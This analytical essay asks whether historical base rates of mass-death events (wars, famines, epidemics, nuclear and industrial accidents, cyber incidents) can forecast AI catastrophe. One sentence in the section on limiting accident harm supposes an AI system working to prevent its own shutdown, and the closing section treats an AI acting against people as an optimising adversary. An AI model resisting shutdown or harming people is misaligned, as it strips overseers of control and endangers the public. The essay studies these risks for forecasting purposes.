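Soldiers can scatter, but cities cannot, and nuclear weapons raised the number of people a war could kill far above anything earlier weapons could achieve. Realised deaths went the other way. The deadliest major-power wars since 1945 on Cederman and colleagues' list are Vietnam, with 1.9 million battle deaths, and Korea, with 1.3 million. The Second World War had 26.5 million. (The list ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.)

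Estimates of the death toll from a full nuclear war depend mainly on the war's effect on the climate. In the modelling behind the figure of more than 5 billion deaths, the explosions kill about 360 million people and famine kills the rest. Soot from burning cities rises too high for rain to wash it out, so the cooling it causes lasts for years. The modellers also assume that countries stop trading food. Critics expect much less soot to reach that height. They include a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory that simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan. The dispute is about how much of a modern city would burn and how far the smoke would rise, and no past war can settle it. Even 360 million deaths would be about five times the toll of the Second World War, including civilians.

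There is also little evidence about how survivors would cope. In another chapter of the study that contains Dupuy's index, the historian Theodore Ropp noted that the industrial countries that recovered from the world wars had massive help from undamaged regions. Such help might not come after a full nuclear war. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus once gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons exploded. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin thought that estimate was too high.

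The major powers have suffered fewer war deaths since the invention of nuclear weapons, the most destructive ever built, and many people credit deterrence. When each side can destroy the other after being attacked, neither gains from starting a war. If this explanation is right, a technology can raise the worst possible death toll while making large wars less likely. A new weapon's effect on how often wars start is also hard to predict. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* finds that wars were less frequent when military conditions favoured the attacker, the opposite of the conventional view.

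Luck would also explain the peace since 1945. A world that survived crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis by chance would have the same record as one that deterrence kept safe. The peace may also be too short to need an explanation. In his 2018 paper, Aaron Clauset simulated the wars of 1823 to 2003 on the assumption that the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes never changed. Periods as violent as 1914 to 1945 and periods as peaceful as the decades since were both fairly ordinary outcomes. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

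Only four wars since 1945 on Cederman and colleagues' list reached 10,000 battle deaths. The tail exponent estimated from these wars is about 0.32, close to the figure for the whole period since 1789, but four wars are too few to reveal even a large change in the tail.

### Realised deaths and possible deaths

In his exchange with Grilo over extinction risk, Clare argued that the Second World War was so much larger than earlier wars because globalisation and weapons such as machine guns and bombs had made larger wars possible. He added that the distribution of war death tolls has probably changed again since. He and Martin illustrate the limits on earlier wars with the Paraguayan War of 1864–1870, which may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people and about 5% of the combined population of the four countries involved. Nobody then had the means to inflict such destruction on the rest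 of humanity.

Grilo replied that conflict deaths as a share of world population show no clear trend over the past 600 years, even though weapons have improved enormously. The Thirty Years' War killed about 0.4% of humanity in battle, and the First World War killed about 0.5%, though it lasted four years rather than 30. He added that as people get better at causing damage, they usually also get better at preventing it. For example, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962.

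Clare's causal claim about the Second World War goes further than the data allow, because the tail of the distribution of war deaths began to thicken so early. Grilo's finding of no trend is also uncertain, because records of early conflicts are so incomplete that they could hide a real rise or fall. An arsenal 89% below its 1962 peak is still far more destructive than anything that existed in 1900.

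Grilo and Clare can still both be right about the main point, because they describe different quantities. Grilo's series measures how many people wars have killed, while Clare is concerned with how many a war could kill with the weapons available. Because a catalogue of past wars records only actual deaths, possible deaths have to be estimated from other evidence, such as the number and power of warheads and the food supply of the countries they might hit. The same would be true of AI in warfare.

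The expected and recorded death tolls of war can differ for a long time. Suppose that since 1945 there had been a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The expected toll would be 10 million deaths a year, yet there would be a 44% chance of no such war in all 81 years. If the annual chance had instead been 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, and the most likely record would still be one with no nuclear war.

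## What happens to a base rate when the cause changes

A yearly risk calculated from past events is a sound forecast only if the pattern of events does not change, an assumption called stationarity. Conscription, hospitals and nuclear weapons are all reasons to doubt that assumption for war. There is more reason to doubt it for AI, because a forecaster would be using a rate calculated from other causes, which may work quite differently.

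### Rate, scale and shape

A base rate can go out of date in three ways. The rate changes if events happen more or less often. The scale changes if every toll rises or falls by the same factor, for example because a new drug saves half the victims of every epidemic. The shape changes if the largest events become more or less common compared with the smaller ones, which for a power law means a new tail exponent.

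The table uses a hypothetical hazard that kills at least 1,000 people once a year on average, with a tail exponent of 0.5. It shows how often larger tolls would occur after each kind of change.

| Change | At least 1,000 deaths | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every year | Every 32 years | Every 1,000 years |
| Half as many events | Every 2 years | Every 63 years | Every 2,000 years |
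| Every toll halved | Every 1.4 years | Every 45 years | Every 1,400 years |
| Tail exponent rises to 0.6 | Every year | Every 63 years | Every 4,000 years |

Halving every toll reduces the count of large events by as much as cutting the number of events by 29%, so we cannot tell the two changes apart by counting large events. The higher exponent makes a billion deaths four times rarer without changing how often the hazard kills 1,000, so someone who tracked only the total number of events would miss the change.

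The rarer an event is, the longer it takes to detect a change in its rate. By the rule of three, if an event used to happen every year, three years without one are good evidence that the rate has fallen. If it used to happen every 1,000 years, equally good evidence takes 3,000 years. Changes in the distribution of severity can also take a long time to detect. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a power law to the 51 largest wars of 1823–2003 and got a tail exponent of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. Detecting a rise in the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would take about 100 such wars, or some 350 years at the same pace.

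Even a halving of the rate of large wars can be hard to distinguish from chance. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But 62% of the histories that Clauset simulated, in which the process generating wars never changed, contained a period at least as peaceful. It would take about another century of such peace to show a real change, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003.

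Other researchers find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that date it to around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. Researchers disagree partly about what to divide by. If the number of states rises from 50 to 200, the number of pairs that could fight rises from 1,225 to 19,900, so a constant number of wars would look like a sixteenfold decline per pair. Dividing deaths by world population has a similar effect, and Clauset objects that it treats population growth in Canada as a reason to expect more violence in a war in Yemen. This choice also affects forecasts, since Taleb puts the average wait for a conflict with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years in raw numbers but 52 years if past tolls are scaled up to today's population.

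Changes in record-keeping can also be mistaken for changes in the world. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* draws on 5,338 Chinese epidemic records, only 247 of which predate the Ming dynasty, and warns that better documentation may explain part of the increase in recorded epidemics.

A total can stay stable while its causes change. Clauset finds it mysterious that constant rules fit the record of wars over two centuries in which populations, states and weapons changed so much. He suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may have offset the peace in Europe. If so, the constancy is a coincidence and could end.

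### Famine in the twentieth century

The rate of famine has changed more visibly. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, the Chinese famine of 1959–1961. If each of the ten had been equally likely to fall in either half, the chance of at most one falling in the second would have been about 1%.

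But Steinhardt's threshold rises with population, so a famine had to kill about 1.6 million people to qualify in 1900 and about 6 million in 2000. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* uses a fixed threshold of 100,000 deaths and reports a much smaller fall in new famines, from about five a decade before 1950 to about four afterwards. Deaths fell far more, from 130 million in 1870–1970 to under 9 million in 1970–2022. These figures imply that the average toll per famine fell from about 2.7 million to 0.4 million.

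The distribution of famine sizes seems to have changed more in shape than in scale. If every famine had become one-sixth as deadly, many would have fallen below the 100,000 deaths needed to be counted, but the count fell by only a fifth. The largest famines must have become rarer relative to smaller ones, unless better reporting of small recent famines kept the count up. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) notes that the list's compilers consider it a catalogue suited to general conclusions, not precise statistics.

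There is good evidence about why famine tolls fell. Similar weather caused two famines in northern China, which killed 9 to 13 million people in the 1870s and half a million in the 1920s, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). By the 1920s, better transport had made prompt relief possible. Larger harvests, healthcare and trade also helped, and war and oppressive government became the main causes of the famines that still killed many people.

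Those political causes can return. *Five levels of famine prevention* reports that around 2000 some experts thought famine might soon disappear, but that famines in Somalia and Sudan changed that view. *Food prices and food crises since 2020* finds that the share of Africans who die in famines has fallen markedly since the 1980s, but that food crises have become more common since 2016.

### The view from 1900

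Someone who extrapolated death rates from 1900 would have been far too pessimistic about infectious disease. In that year pneumonia and influenza, tuberculosis, and diarrhoeal disease together killed about 1 in 190 American women and girls, according to figures in *Trends in Mortality Among Females in the United States, 1900–2010*. Adjusted for age, the 1900 death rate was about 23 times the 2010 rate for pneumonia and influenza and about 1,000 times the 2010 rate for tuberculosis.

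In January 1898, people could see that deaths from infectious disease were falling, but not whether the fall would last. *The Diminishing Mortality from Infectious Diseases*, an unsigned article published that month in the journal *The Hospital*, considered two explanations. Sanitation might have reduced the deaths, or the diseases might run in cycles of 20 to 30 years and be near a low point. The statistics did not go back far enough to show which was right, but the writer noticed that epidemics now fluctuated less than before, which a cycle would not explain. *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality Rates, Spain, 1980–2011* (López-Cuadrado, Llácer and colleagues, 2014) attributes the fall in industrialised countries to better sanitation, infrastructure, nutrition and vaccines.

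None of this would have helped anyone predict the 1918 influenza, which killed at least 17 million people in the middle of the decline. Routine deaths from a cause can fall while the tail of its death tolls stays heavy. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. They put today's chance near the bottom of that range, at about once in 400 years, but think that new diseases from animals could triple the risk of extreme epidemics in the coming decades.

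Famines killed at least 100 million people in the nineteenth century, so a forecast based on that toll would have been at least a million deaths a year. That was about six times too high for the period after 1970, but it would not have predicted that a single famine would kill about 30 million people in China. A forecast based on nineteenth-century wars would have been too low, since the Second World War killed about ten times as many soldiers as any of them.

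Extrapolating a trend was no more reliable. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, that war was "steadily declining" and cited nearly forty years of peace.

### Years or doublings of output

The forecast depends heavily on whether we count catastrophes per year or per doubling of world output, a question Steinhardt raises. His rate for events that kill 10% of humanity is 0.002 a year, or about one event since 1500. World output has doubled roughly eight times since then, so the same rate is about 0.13 per doubling.

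| Clock | Doublings in the next 25 years | Chance of a 10% event in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | – | 5% |
| Doublings, with 1% annual growth | 0.4 | 5% |
| Doublings, with 3% annual growth | 1.1 | 13% |
| Doublings, with 10% annual growth | 3.4 | 36% |

The two clocks agree at 1% growth because growth has averaged close to 1% since 1500. They diverge as growth speeds up, so the choice between them would matter most if AI caused an economic boom.

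Steinhardt doubts that the data show catastrophes keeping pace with economic doublings rather than calendar years. His catalogue contains 80 events since the year 0 that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. About 5 of them should fall after 1900 if they kept pace with calendar years, and about 40 if they kept pace with doublings. The actual number is around 20, but gaps in the older records inflate the recent share. The timing within the twentieth century is harder to reconcile with doublings, because most of the century's economic growth came after 1950, whereas 16 of the 19 wars, famines and epidemics he lists came before.

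### Perrier's threshold model

Both clocks assume that risk builds up steadily, but a cause might do no harm for years and then kill many people at once. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models this with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes produce sudden jumps.

The model has a parameter α, which could stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks on an AI system. Below a critical value α_c, the system settles into a safe state. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state x. The loss Y is

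Y = 0 if α < α_c

Y = g(x) if α ≥ α_c

where g converts the size of the jump into harm. The parameter fluctuates at random and sometimes crosses the threshold. Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is then practically the same as the chance of a crossing, so developers could limit the risk by keeping α well below α_c.

That conclusion holds only if every crossing is disastrous, which his assumptions do not guarantee. His theorem assumes that the jump grows without limit as α approaches α_c from above. The largest losses then come only from values just past the threshold, and α seldom lands in that narrow range. If x is proportional to (α − α_c)^(−m) and the loss to x^p, the chance of a loss above y falls as y^(−1/(mp)), a power law that arises even if α itself has no heavy tail. With m = 1/2 and p = 2, for example, the tail exponent is 1.

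His main example, a type of jump called a fold, behaves differently. Its size grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a huge loss requires a huge α, and the losses have a heavy tail only if α already has one.

Perrier calls this a "toy model". It uses no data on deaths caused by AI, and he leaves open what α would measure in a real system, so it cannot supply a probability. But it does show why a clean record may be uninformative, since a thousand systems below the threshold would cause no losses, whatever happened above it. A model with a constant event rate would not predict that a system will cross the threshold. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses such a model, which treats the frequency and size of AI losses separately.

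### Combining an old mechanism with a new one

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will behave like past causes can estimate the risk under each possibility and weight the results. Suppose that the old mechanisms imply an annual extinction risk of 10^(−13), close to Grilo's 2023 estimate for war, and that a new mechanism would imply 10^(−3). With 99% of the weight on the old mechanisms, the risk is

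0.99 × 10^(−13) + 0.01 × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−5)

or 1 in 100,000 a year. The old mechanisms contribute about one part in 100 million of this. If their estimate were a million times higher, the total would rise by only 1%, whereas cutting the weight on the new mechanism to 0.1% would cut the total tenfold. Greenblatt made a similar point about averaging curves fitted to war deaths, but those curves all described the same wars. Here the second term describes a process about which the wars contain no evidence.

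*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific risk assessments. A report's estimate of a one in a billion chance of disaster holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

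Experts have miscalculated because they left out a cause. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produced more heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted a reaction involving lithium-7.

The 1% and the 10^(−3) are guesses, so the result of 10^(−5) is no more reliable than they are. Someone who chose 10^(−6) for both would get a new-mechanism risk of 10^(−12), and no death toll could show which estimate was right.

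One reply is that ignoring the new mechanism is also a guess, and a more confident one. If the mechanism would carry a risk of 10^(−3), keeping the total near 10^(−13) requires giving it a weight below about one in ten billion. Ord and colleagues add that doubt about a tiny estimate can hardly lower it, since almost any alternative is higher. They argue that even if their own method has a 90% chance of being wrong, a published risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

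*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people often have to act on rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on, and doing nothing is also a choice. These are good reasons to make an estimate, but they don't justify trusting any particular one.

The method could also seem to justify fear of anything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but the critics dispute those probabilities. Ord and colleagues' answer is better because it makes the weight given to a risk depend on evidence for a mechanism.

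### Evidence for the weight

One source of evidence is how often similar estimates have failed. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to flawed arguments, citing an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Estimating base rates from the viewpoint of 1900 is a small test, which suggests that errors of a factor of ten are common. But moving from 10^(−13) to 10^(−3) implies an error of a factor of ten billion, and the errors for disease and most famine went in the opposite direction. The historical failures therefore justify widening an estimate much more than they justify that jump.

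If a proposed mechanism would cause frequent small disasters as well as large ones, people can also test it by comparing the predicted number of small disasters with the number that happen, as engineers can for reactor accidents. This test may be unavailable, however, because in Perrier's model a system below the threshold causes no losses to count.

That leaves direct evidence about the mechanism, such as tests of whether AI systems can and do take each step a catastrophe would require. Researchers have no agreed way to turn such evidence into a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that researchers disagree about how to structure the scenarios and what numbers to put in them. Even so, direct evidence can change the weight given to the new mechanism much faster than waiting can. A test result that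 is ten times as likely if the new mechanism is real as if it isn't would raise a weight of 1% to about 9%, while ten more years without a catastrophe would lower it only to 0.99%.

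## Industrial and nuclear accidents as a model for AI accidents

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers, much like AI forecasters today, had to estimate the chance of a disaster they had almost no experience with, using what they knew about how one might unfold. Reactors have now run long enough for researchers to judge how accurate the engineers' estimates were.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

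The engineers' method, probabilistic safety assessment, starts with a list of events that could set off an accident. For each one, they work out which safeguards would have to fail before the reactor core melted, estimate the probability of each failure and multiply. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. The core then melts once in 10 million years:

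1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood that destroys the pipe and both pumps comes once in 10,000 years, the true frequency is about 1,000 times higher than the calculated one, even though the figure for each part is correct.

The Rasmussen Report of 1975, an assessment for the US government, estimated that serious core damage would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected such an accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A retrospective study in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also cover expenses and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been partly lucky.

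Later experience supports the same conclusion. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article by the campaign group WISE International, quotes a count of 23 core melts, 32 times as many as the theory predicted. The figures imply about one melt every 640 reactor-years. Human error caused 17 of the 23, but technical failures alone melted cores at more than eight times the predicted rate.

Specialists in the method blame its scope rather than its logic. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports their view that many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so the results should not be read as the total risk. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. An assessment that left those out would underestimate the risk by a factor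 of 20, which is most of the gap. That figure is hard to reconcile with a count that attributes most core melts to human error, so researchers don't fully agree on what the early assessments missed.

Anyone who estimates AI risk from a list of possible failures can make the same mistakes by leaving out causes or treating linked failures as independent. Reactor engineers could use actual core melts to correct their estimates, but there have been no comparable AI catastrophes yet.

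### Accident costs since Three Mile Island

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used past accidents, rather than diagrams of the plant, to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. They searched reports, company filings and newspapers for any accident, from the uranium mine to the waste store, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They gave each accident a single cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and $6 million for every death.

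The version Wheatley and colleagues published in 2017 compares the costs of 175 events. A companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), counts 216 events, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. The rate of these larger accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and has since stayed near 0.003 a year, or just over one accident a year across the 388 reactors then in operation.

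The distribution of costs changed earlier, around the time of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In the 2015 draft, the median cost of an accident above the $20 million threshold falls from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail becomes much heavier. Eleven of the 15 costliest accidents happened before 1980, but the three costliest (Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan) came later. The later costs follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5 to 0.6, so an accident ten times as costly is 25 to 32% as likely.

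One explanation is that reforms after Three Mile Island, such as control-room simulators, prevented moderate accidents but not the rare ones in which every safeguard fails. Operators may also have started reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median without making anyone safer. The draft also splits the data at 1980 because the plotted costs seem to change there, which makes the difference between the two periods look more significant than it is. Still, the record is a good reason not to treat a fall in the number or typical size of AI accidents as proof that the worst ones have become less likely.

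The fitted curve also gives a rate for losses as large as Fukushima's, which the draft puts at $166 billion. With 1.16 accidents a year above $20 million and a tail exponent of 0.55, the annual rate is

1.16 × (166,000 / 20)^(−0.55) ≈ 0.008

or about once in 120 years. The published range of models gives a 50% chance of such a loss within 60 to 150 years, which corresponds to an average wait of roughly 90 to 220 years. These figures ignore any safety improvements since Fukushima. They also depend heavily on the model. The loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year is $54 billion under the draft's mildest assumptions and $332 billion under its harshest.

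Some nuclear experts reject this approach, arguing that every reactor is unique and that each accident leads to changes that make the next one different. After the Windscale fire in England in 1957, for example, designers adopted multiple barriers against the release of radiation. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in other industries that also learn from their mistakes. But their own data partly support the critics, because the frequency and costs of accidents changed within a few decades.

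The cost estimates are open to dispute. Felder (2009), in *A critical assessment of energy accident studies*, had already asked researchers in this field to publish their databases and define economic damage more precisely. Wheatley and colleagues put their data online, but their single figure for each accident still combines very different kinds of loss. These figures can also change a lot. The draft of their paper puts Chernobyl at $32 billion, about a fifth of Fukushima. In the published version, the two disasters together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents combined, which is hard to reach without a much higher figure for Chernobyl. A new estimate for one accident can therefore change the shape of the whole tail.

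### Dragon kings

A dragon king is an outlier produced by a different mechanism from the rest of the events, so a curve fitted to small accidents will underestimate how often it happens. In a reactor, that mechanism might be one failure setting off others faster than the operators can respond.

The best evidence comes from radiation releases. The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as much radiation released. The draft analyses 15 accidents that score above 3.5. Four of them (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) score between 7.3 and 8.0, and the other 11 score about 5 or lower. The curve fitted to the smaller accidents predicts only one score of 7.3 or more.

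Wheatley and colleagues found that a model with a separate group of large accidents fits significantly better (p = 0.04), but this is fairly weak evidence. If the slope of the curve were one standard error lower, the curve would predict three such accidents instead of one, and four would be unremarkable. The evidence for costs is weaker still, with p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) considers the radiation and cost data together and concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, although it notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests.

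If AI accidents have a threshold like the one in Perrier's model, a smooth curve could fit thousands of minor incidents and still do little to predict the next large one. It would be more useful to study how minor incidents almost became serious. Nuclear researchers now do this with "precursors", events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* breaks down 1,250 events by their causes and chains of failure. Sornette and Ayoub calculate from precursor data that reactor designs focused on external hazards could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years of operating the world's reactors.

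### Deaths, money and radiation

The tail of the nuclear accident distribution is measured in money, and ranking accidents by cost gives a very different order from ranking them by radiation. The table uses figures from the 2015 draft, and its last column gives each accident's rating on the official International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7.

| Accident | Cost (2013 dollars) | Radiation score | Official level |
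|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166 billion | 7.5 | 7 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32 billion | 8.0 | 7 |
| Rocky Flats, US, 1957 | $8.2 billion | 5.2 | 5 |
| Sellafield, UK, July 1955 | $2.9 billion | −2.4 | 3 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $2.8 billion | 7.9 | 5 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | $2.4 billion | 7.3 | 6 |

The accidents at Sellafield and Three Mile Island cost almost the same, but on these scores Three Mile Island released about 20 billion times as much radiation. The official severity scale doesn't track either cost or radiation well. Each level is supposed to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, but costs rise only about 2.7 times per level, and Fukushima would have to be rated 10.6 to reflect its cost.

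Nuclear accidents rank differently by deaths than by cost. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* attributes at least 573 immediate deaths to the evacuation at Fukushima, the costliest accident in the nuclear record, and projects hundreds more from cancer. At $6 million each, the 573 deaths make up about 2% of the accident's estimated cost. Many earthquakes have killed more people, and the tail exponent for nuclear accident costs cannot be used as the exponent for deaths.

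Dams have killed far more people than reactors. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam and others in central China failed after a typhoon. Estimates of the deaths range from about 26,000 to 240,000, partly because some include deaths from the famine and disease that followed. At $6 million a death, that would be $156 billion to $1.4 trillion, excluding property damage. Depending on the estimate, Banqiao would rank just below Fukushima or far above it. The toll from the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, is also disputed, with estimates from about 2,300 in an early official count to about 16,000.

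A few events like these account for most of the deaths. *The costs of failure* (Sovacool, 2008) lists 279 major energy accidents between 1907 and 2007, with 182,156 deaths. *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost* (Kim, Ryu and Sovacool, 2023) covers 4,450 accidents between 1800 and 2018, with more than 278,000 deaths. The longer list has 16 times as many accidents but about 1.5 times as many deaths. Banqiao probably accounts for much of both totals, so uncertainty about its death toll makes any estimate of the average toll uncertain too.

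The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland documented 6,227 energy-related accidents from 1970 to 2005 in its severe-accident database. Burgherr and Hirschberg (2008) used that database in *A Comparative Analysis of Accident Risks* to compare the main energy sources. They based the risks of coal, oil, gas and hydropower on recorded accidents, but the risk of nuclear power on predictions from probabilistic safety assessments. Any error in those predictions therefore affects only the estimate for nuclear power.

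For accidents outside industry and transport, such as fires and collapsing buildings, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti counted 62,822 deaths in 1,062 events. Their tail exponent of 0.81 implies that an accident that kills at least 100 people has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of killing at least 80 million, or 1% of humanity. No fire or collapsing building could kill that many people, so the curve must end well before 1%, mostly for physical reasons. Even the highest estimate of deaths from the Banqiao dam failure is about 0.006% of the people alive in 1975.

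### What keeps an industrial accident small

A burst dam can release only the water behind it, and a chemical plant can release only the poison in its tanks. Engineers can measure these amounts in advance and use them to set an upper limit on the damage, without extrapolating from past death tolls. An AI system has no such stock. Running another copy takes little beyond computing power, and a fault can cause harm repeatedly without being used up. The harm is limited instead by the available computers and what the copies control. For example, a system that operates one dam's gates can release no more water than that dam holds, but copies of it might operate the gates of 500 dams.

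Distance also limits the harm from industrial accidents. If a cloud of poison settles evenly over a circle, making the circle ten times as wide reduces the concentration to a hundredth, so people far enough away are safe even if nobody warns them. Distance offers little protection from an AI accident, because copies of the system may already be running on every continent and a network can carry a harmful instruction any distance without weakening it.

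Shared faults make years with many accidents more likely, even when the average number of accidents stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident every year. If the accidents are independent, there will be one a year on average, and a year with ten or more will come about once in 10 million years. Now suppose that all the plants run identical software, and that a fault in it causes an accident at every plant at the same time, on average once in 1,000 years. The average is still one accident a year, but the accidents happen 1,000 at a time, usually after centuries in which the system would have looked perfectly safe.

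However, identical copies don't always fail together. A fault that appears only after an unusual request will usually show up in one place at a time, and the developer can then correct every copy much faster than reactors can be rebuilt. The greater danger comes from triggers that reach all the copies at once, such as a faulty update. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations in this way, without involving an AI system or an attacker.

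The remaining limit on an accident's harm is how people respond. They can flee, shut a valve or bring in help from places the accident has not reached, though a response can also do harm, as the evacuation at Fukushima did. People can intervene to limit harm from software too. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies it had not yet infected began switching off their computers by hand. Switching off a system is harder if hospitals and power grids depend on it, or if the people responding need it to communicate. Shutdown could fail completely if an AI system worked to prevent it, but that would be more like an attack than an accident.

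### The record of cyber events

Insurance claims provide the closest record of software failures with shared causes. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues used a language model to find claims from 2020 to 2024 that had a common cause. They grouped more than 5,000 of these claims into over 150 events that each affected at least two organisations. Some events were attacks and others, like CrowdStrike's update, were accidents.

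Henderson and colleagues measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims in the data. The sizes are consistent with a power law with a density exponent of 1.74. The tail exponent is therefore 0.74, and an event ten times as large is 10^(−0.74), or about 18%, as likely. (The paper misprints this power as −1.74.) A lognormal curve and a power law with a cutoff fit very slightly better, but not by enough to choose between them. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

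| Size compared with the largest event of 2020–2024 | Average estimated wait | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The last column shows how much the estimates varied when Henderson and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data. At 100 times the largest event, the standard deviation is already three times the estimate.

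They also compared the second row with an older list of economic losses. If the largest event, a 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, cost $1 billion, the curve predicts about one $10 billion event in 28 years, but the older list contains nine since 1998. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the listed losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion. This may explain the mismatch, but it also suggests the risk has changed over time, so five recent years may be a poor guide to the next 200.

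None of these figures is a death toll. The MOVEit breach, in which attackers stole data, affected more organisations than the attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, but the Change Healthcare attack was more likely to harm patients. To use the cyber curve to estimate how likely large death tolls are, a forecaster would need to know how many people die when a given number of organisations lose their systems. That depends on which organisations they are and how long they can manage without those systems.

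## Attackers who seek the greatest harm

An optimising adversary chooses, from all the actions open to it, the one it expects to do the most harm. It can study a target, compare plans and wait for a good moment, whereas a cooling pipe breaks wherever the metal is weakest. Accidents involve no such adversary, so anyone who worries about an AI system acting against people has to ask how much an adversary would change the probability of extreme death tolls.

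### Why attackers differ from earthquakes

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Experts supplied probabilities for each step of an attack, such as the choice of target, and the department multiplied them together, a method it borrowed from reactor engineers.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), lists mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and doubts about how the assessment represented terrorists. Five members of the review committee explained those doubts in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The experts had treated terrorists' decisions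 as random events, like earthquakes. For the attacks of 11 September 2001, they would have multiplied a small probability that al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center by another that it would choose planes, and the risk would have looked insignificant even though al-Qaeda did not choose at random.

The analogy is only partly fair, because an assessment that covers thousands of possible attacks should give each one a small probability and add them up to get the total risk. The mistake is to spread probability across many plans when a capable attacker would concentrate on the few that suit it best. Parnell and colleagues wanted models that derive the attacker's best choice from its aims. In one of their proposals, the defender invests first, the attacker sees this and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever it has prepared. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt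 all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

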